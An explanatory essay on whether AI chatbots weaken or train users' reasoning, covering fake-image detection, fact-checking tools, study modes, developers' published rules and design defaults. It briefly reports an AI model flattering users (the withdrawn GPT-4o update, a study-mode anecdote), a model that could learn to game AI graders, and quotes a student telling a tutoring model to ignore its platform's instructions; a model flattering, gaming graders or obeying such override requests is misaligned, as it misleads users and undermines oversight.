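The chatbot did sometimes give people something to look for. 24tv.ua's *Исследование MIT показало, что ChatGPT и Claude могут ослаблять критическое мышление*, which relays a report in the Guardian, describes a case in which the chatbot suggested looking closely at a police badge, which exposed the picture as fake. The tip helps with another picture only if that picture has a badge, or if the person learns more generally that image generators often garble emblems and lettering, though newer ones may not.

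Conversations that directed attention to flaws in images were followed by slightly better detection of fakes, but the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. All the fakes came from one dataset, so even a strong result wouldn't show that the tips worked on fakes from newer image generators.

The chatbot may not have had much visual skill to teach, because much of its success came from looking things up. In a small pilot, it judged every item correctly when it had both the image and Google results, but only 43% when it had the image without the search results. One participant said it had taught them to cross-check stories against several credible sources, which is sound advice but of little use in a test where people must judge a story from a headline and a picture.

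Danry told MIT News that AI systems which "ask" teach better than those which "tell". In the four-week study, the chatbot's use of guiding questions had a correlation of 0.29 with participants' accuracy on fakes after the conversation (*p* = 0.047). The researchers examined more than a dozen strategies, so one result like this could easily arise by chance. They also didn't assign the strategies at random, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well. The logic experiment by Danry and colleagues is better evidence that questions can help during a task, but neither study shows that questions teach people to spot fakes.

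### When to ask for a verdict and when for a lesson

In May 2023, a fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon spread online and briefly moved the stock market. Someone deciding whether to repost the picture or sell stock needed to know immediately whether there had been an explosion, and didn't have time to first learn how to spot generated images.

A quick verdict is useful only if the system has evidence, though, and breaking news often has no fact-check to retrieve. Althea handles such cases poorly. On a benchmark of real claims, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.80 for refuted claims, 0.68 for supported ones, and 0.23 for those with insufficient or conflicting evidence. In the first minutes after the Pentagon picture appeared, the best reply would have been that no official source had confirmed an explosion, with the time of the latest search. The reader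 could then have waited before judging or sharing the picture.

Teaching readers how to check a story makes more sense for a type of hoax that keeps coming back. One of Althea's claims was that China had developed the world's first humanoid pregnancy robot. When Churina and colleagues tested it on several general-purpose tools, Perplexity, an AI search engine, judged it true. The next such story may involve a different country and machine, but readers can check it the same way, by finding out who is supposed to have built the machine and whether anyone independent has seen it work. A tool could ask readers to try this before it shows its verdict.

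The Althea results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a reader might lose through such practice. If she checked five claims alone instead of reading verdicts, she would get about half an answer fewer right on average (5 × 0.108). If practice added 16 percentage points to her later accuracy, she would make up the loss after judging four more claims without help. If it added only 4 points, as in the harsh test of who returned, she would need about 14. If it added nothing, or if she could always get a reliable verdict, she would be better off reading the verdicts.

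## Study modes and developers' rules: how much a system should make its users think

Students who use chatbots, much like news readers, choose between getting an answer and practising how to reach one. In 2025 three large developers made this choice a setting. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for its chatbot Claude in April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer*. OpenAI followed with study mode in July and Google with Guided Learning in August. With the setting on, the chatbot asks what the user already knows, gives hints and checks understanding as it goes. Google's launch post, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), includes a picture of the same physics homework problem with and without the setting. Ordinary Gemini gives the information at once, while Guided Learning starts breaking the problem into steps.

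The difference comes largely from hidden instructions, as it did in the Turkish school trial. OpenAI wrote its instructions with teachers and scientists, and admits that relying on them causes some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). Google uses models trained for teaching in addition to instructions. It tells Gemini to guide users to a homework answer instead of providing it directly (Meares, *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, 2025).

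None of the modes is hard to escape:

| | If the user asks for the answer | Turning it on and off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study mode | Encourages the user to work it out, but gives in to repeated requests | The user selects "Study" and can delete it from the message box |
| Google's Guided Learning | Works through the steps with the user | The user selects it under the message box |
| Anthropic's learning mode | Asks guiding questions | The user picks it from a menu |

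Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that study mode usually responds to a direct request for an answer with a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. In Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new Study Mode is designed to help you learn*, a simulated student repeatedly demanded the answer to a problem about a train's speed, and the chatbot kept returning to the information in the question. But an OpenAI representative said the chatbot would eventually give the solution. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, also warns that study mode sometimes answers directly.

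Other people can sometimes make the choice for the user. Some universities can require study mode in ordinary chats, though not in custom chatbots or project folders. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically given users it believes are 13 to 17 a separate version of ChatGPT, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If a teen seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder points them to study mode. Teens or parents can also set "Study Hours", during which new chats open in study mode. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that while the accounts are linked, teens can't change settings their parents manage. Teens can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notification, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (2026).

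### Evidence from the developers' own trials

The companies that sell these modes ran the main trials of them. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of over 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode in nominally 40-minute sessions, while a control group used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources without AI summaries. The study-mode groups scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, which would turn a mark of 60 into 69. In neuroscience, OpenAI couldn't distinguish their results from the control group's.

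Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a longer trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs on a shared device. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of classes with ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled, but states that dropout was unrelated to the use of Gemini.

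Both trials compared students who used a guided mode with students who had no chatbot, so they can't show that the guidance itself helped. Ordinary chatbots can also raise scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an off-the-shelf AI system. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. The gain in Sierra Leone was almost the same, but the students, tests and length of use were too different to show that the two tools work equally well.

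Testing the guidance requires a third group that uses the same model without it. The Turkish trial had such a group, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reviews another trial that did. In that other trial, guided use raised unassisted scores by 0.86 standard deviations, and unguided use raised them by 0.09. The commercial modes need to be tested with the same comparison.

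Outside tests of the modes are mostly informal. *TeachLM* (2025), which presents a tutoring model of its own, describes dozens of conversations with all three. The chatbots sometimes gave answers away, relied on multiple-choice questions and responded badly to confusion. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions. But students were mainly looking for answers in only 5% of the conversations, so this result shows little about how Gemini responds to a student determined to get a solution.

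### What developers tell their models to do

A study mode affects only the chats in which it is turned on. For other chats, developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents, so the table lists the versions it summarises.

| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions) |
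|---|---|---|
| Independent thinking | Encourage it, and be wary of promoting Claude's own views | Help people explore questions without steering them towards an agenda |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and don't foster other kinds | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance |
| Flattery | Don't flatter | Be a sounding board, and don't change the facts to please the user |
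| Wish for a plain answer | Respect the person's choices and avoid unrequested lectures | Follow instructions and likely intentions without overstepping |

Anthropic's rule on dependence is more relevant to reasoning than OpenAI's rule on reliance, which is mainly about relationships. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it, but the rule changes if the person has said they want to improve. OpenAI's addition for under-18s, announced with ChatGPT for Teens, is also mainly about relationships and instructs the model not to encourage emotional dependence. But a student with no emotional attachment to a chatbot could still be unable to start an essay without it.

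OpenAI deals with tutoring mostly through its rules about whose instructions take priority. In an example from the first Model Spec, published in 2024, a learning platform has told the model to give hints and never full solutions. A student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve 2*x* + 3 = 7. The model should ask her what to do first to isolate *x*, because the platform's instructions outrank hers. If the same student used an ordinary ChatGPT account, no platform would have told the model to withhold solutions, so it should normally tell her that *x* is 2.

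These documents set out what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, the educator Leon Furze (2025) describes testing study mode while posing as a literature student. When he asked what the point of the lesson was, ChatGPT told him that strong literature students ask such deep questions. This is one anecdote about an early version. *HumanAgencyBench* is more systematic, and its average scores were low for behaviours that closely resemble those the rules call for.

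### Should designers change the default?

The argument for building more guidance into ordinary chatbots has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Defaults already shape how people think.
2. Some defaults damage people's thinking in ways they don't notice.
3. On reflection, people would want to avoid that damage.
4. Designers should therefore change those defaults.

The evidence that defaults matter is strong. Hidden instructions were enough to change exam scores in Turkey, and few people seek out extra work. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) describes a mathematics tutor that offered optional follow-up questions and practice problems after each solution. Students opened the follow-up on 14 of 140 occasions and the practice card on 8 of 93. Some were probably in a hurry or had already understood. A designer still has to choose a default, because a chatbot has to start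 with either an answer or a question. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the same point about cafeterias, which have to put some food at the front of the line.

The claim about unnoticed damage is true of some uses but doubtful as a general rule. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam and didn't realise they had learned less. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect on test scores, perhaps because the students' tasks were different. The Turkish students were supposed to practise solving problems, which the chatbot could do for them, whereas the undergraduates had to understand a new topic, which a good explanation can help with. A chatbot that gives answers by default is therefore most likely to do harm when users are meant to learn by working out the answers themselves.

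There is very little evidence about what people would want on reflection. Most users of the house-price system said they would have preferred a recommendation to having their arguments examined, but they had just finished a tiring task and hadn't seen how either method affected their scores. Researchers could let students use both kinds of chatbot, show them their unassisted test results and ask which default they want for the next month. If most still chose plain answers, designers who withheld them by default could hardly claim to be acting on the students' wishes. Study Hours already lets a teen decide on Sunday how ChatGPT should behave on Tuesday evening, so the share of teens who set the hours themselves would be some evidence of what they want on reflection.

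Even if all three premises are true, a new default could do more harm than the old one. Imagine 100 people ask a chatbot to solve a problem. Twenty are practising for a test, and guidance would save each of them ten minutes of later study. The other 80 only need the result.

- If everyone gets guidance, and the 80 need three minutes each to talk the chatbot out of it, they lose 240 minutes and the students gain 200.
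- If guidance is opt-in, and the students choose it as rarely as they opened the practice cards, the total gain is about 17 minutes.
- If the chatbot asks everyone whether they want to practise, which takes five seconds, and half the students say yes, the students gain 100 minutes and the question uses up about eight.

The numbers are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Opt-in guidance reaches too few people, and compulsory guidance wastes the time of anyone with a good reason to refuse it. Asking a short question about the user's goal mostly avoids both problems, as long as the system doesn't ask it before every answer.

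### Paternalism and wasted time

Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, point out that an AI system meant to protect people's control over their learning can take some of it away by deciding for them when and how to reflect. They held a workshop with 18 students who used ChatGPT alongside a second AI system that commented on how they were working. One tension they identified was between intervening immediately and leaving students room to regulate themselves. An interruption might help a student who is about to copy a program she doesn't understand, but irritate one who had planned to study it afterwards.

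This objection is strongest when people can't see or refuse the friction. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a university mathematics tutor that withholds proofs at first but tells students it will provide them on request, so those who don't ask have at least made a choice. Study mode is worse in this respect because it gives in after repeated requests. Students who don't know this may give up, and those who do learn to keep asking.

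A system shouldn't ask useless questions, even if users can see how to skip them. A reviewer for Android Authority asked Guided Learning what role Substance P, a chemical messenger in the nervous system, plays in fibromyalgia. The chatbot responded by asking what the reviewer already knew about Substance P. Someone who has never heard of it has nothing to reason from, so the question only delays the explanation. It would make more sense to explain first, then ask the user to predict what might happen if a drug blocked the chemical.

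High stakes justify slowing users down only if they have time to think and something useful to think about. A parent whose child has swallowed a button battery needs to hear immediately that this is an emergency. Matching friction to the stakes, a common answer to complaints about wasted time, could delay that warning.

### Unequal benefits and the power to steer

Guidance may help stronger pupils more than weaker ones. In Sierra Leone, the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial mathematical skill. If the average pupil gained 0.258, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one equally far above gained about 0.45. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back. Asking users about their goals wouldn't solve this, because a pupil may want to learn but read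 too poorly to follow a written dialogue. Such pupils might gain more from a worked example or a teacher.

People also disagree about what good reasoning is. A debating coach may want a student to defend whichever side she draws, while a philosophy teacher may want her to argue for her own view. A patient who follows her doctor's advice without studying the evidence may be lazy or sensible. Designers can reduce the problem by using only prompts that nearly everyone would accept, such as pointing out that a figure has no source, but someone still has to decide which missing sources are worth mentioning.

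That gives developers influence that is hard to see. If a chatbot asked for evidence whenever people supported a new tax but let opponents' claims pass, each question could be reasonable even though the overall effect was one-sided. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want developers to align AI systems with people's own goals for knowledge and understanding, but developers still have to interpret those goals. Outsiders could check for bias by submitting equally weak arguments from both sides of many disputes and counting how often the chatbot challenges each side. It would also help if developers published the chatbot's hidden instructions, although a model can pick up a bias in training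 that doesn't appear in them.

### One request from three people

The right response to "Write my argument for this essay" depends on who is asking. A chatbot with no other information could ask, "Is this for a course, or do you just need the text?"

A student has to write about whether her city should make buses free. The assignment is meant to give her practice building an argument, so the chatbot should ask for her position and her best reason. When she says free buses would reduce traffic, it asks whether the new passengers would otherwise have driven or walked. If most would have walked, her reason is weak, and she needs either evidence about drivers or a different reason.

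It isn't yet clear how elaborate such help needs to be. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of two chatbots, both instructed never to write or rewrite a student's essay. One finds the claims and reasons in the draft, scores it, selects critical questions from a prepared set and reviews the revision. The other follows a single tutoring instruction. The comparison can show whether the extra steps are worth having, but not whether students learn more when a chatbot won't write for them, because both chatbots have that restriction.

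If the student lies about the course or insists on getting the text, the chatbot should still give only hints on an account where her university requires guidance. On her own account, it could explain once why writing the argument herself would help, and then respect her decision. Her teacher is better placed than a chatbot to enforce rules about essays.

**A transport consultant** must send a trade magazine 500 words on the same subject by five o'clock. She has her data and has held her view for years. The chatbot should write the argument immediately, then point out in one line that her traffic figure comes from a single city, which she can check in a minute. Asking her to name her best reason first would teach her nothing, and she would probably switch to another chatbot.

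A man with chronic back pain is deciding whether to have surgery and wants a chatbot to write an essay explaining his choice to his family. If the chatbot collects only reasons in favour, it will make him surer without telling him whether he is right, as the chatbot that picked number triples to fit people's guesses did. It can still write the draft, but it should ask what his surgeon said about the likely benefit and the risks of waiting, put the best case against surgery next to the case for it, and list what he doesn't yet know as questions for his next appointment. If he mentions new numbness around the groin or trouble urinating, which can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, the chatbot should stop drafting and tell him to get emergency care.

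### What revenue and approval reward

Students are valuable customers. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* cites company data showing that over a third of Americans aged 18 to 24 use ChatGPT and that more than a quarter of their messages concern learning and schoolwork. Google has offered students a free year of its paid Gemini plan. A study mode lets a company respond to complaints about cheating while keeping the ordinary chatbot a click away. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), even OpenAI's team agrees that standard ChatGPT tends to act as an "answer machine". OpenAI may want students to learn, but if it made guidance the default and its competitors did not, it would risk losing students who just want to finish their homework.

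Engagement is a poor substitute for a measure of learning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) compares 100 conversations on a platform called StudyChat with 400 on chatbots that had course-specific restrictions. The StudyChat conversations scored higher for engagement but lower for orientation towards learning. The restrictions may not explain the difference, because StudyChat was part of weekly coursework, while the others were mostly optional tools that students used near exams. Still, a developer who judged the platforms by engagement alone would have picked StudyChat, where students seemed less interested in learning.

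Training on users' approval pushes in the same direction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Such ratings could also weaken guidance. If students rate hints down and finished solutions up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to give solutions. When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it planned to train the guiding behaviour into its main models, and ratings like these would work against that plan.

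Developers could instead train models on students' later outcomes, which are a better target than a thumbs-up. OpenAI is developing measures that track students' persistence, recall and monitoring of their own learning over time, and can include their exam results. It is studying the measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students and intends to use such outcomes to improve its models. But AI graders produce some of the scores, so a model could learn to hold conversations that merely look like good teaching to the graders. Regular unassisted exams set by someone other than the developer would guard against that.

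Schools and universities can also change the incentives, because they can choose products by what students learn. Google's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* announced plans to let teachers run Guided Learning activities in the company's Classroom software and see how students use them. Teachers, rather than tired students, would then decide when to use Guided Learning, though students could still switch to their personal accounts. Assigning the activities also addresses low uptake. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built the sessions into their lessons, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used Guided Learning for at least 12 hours.
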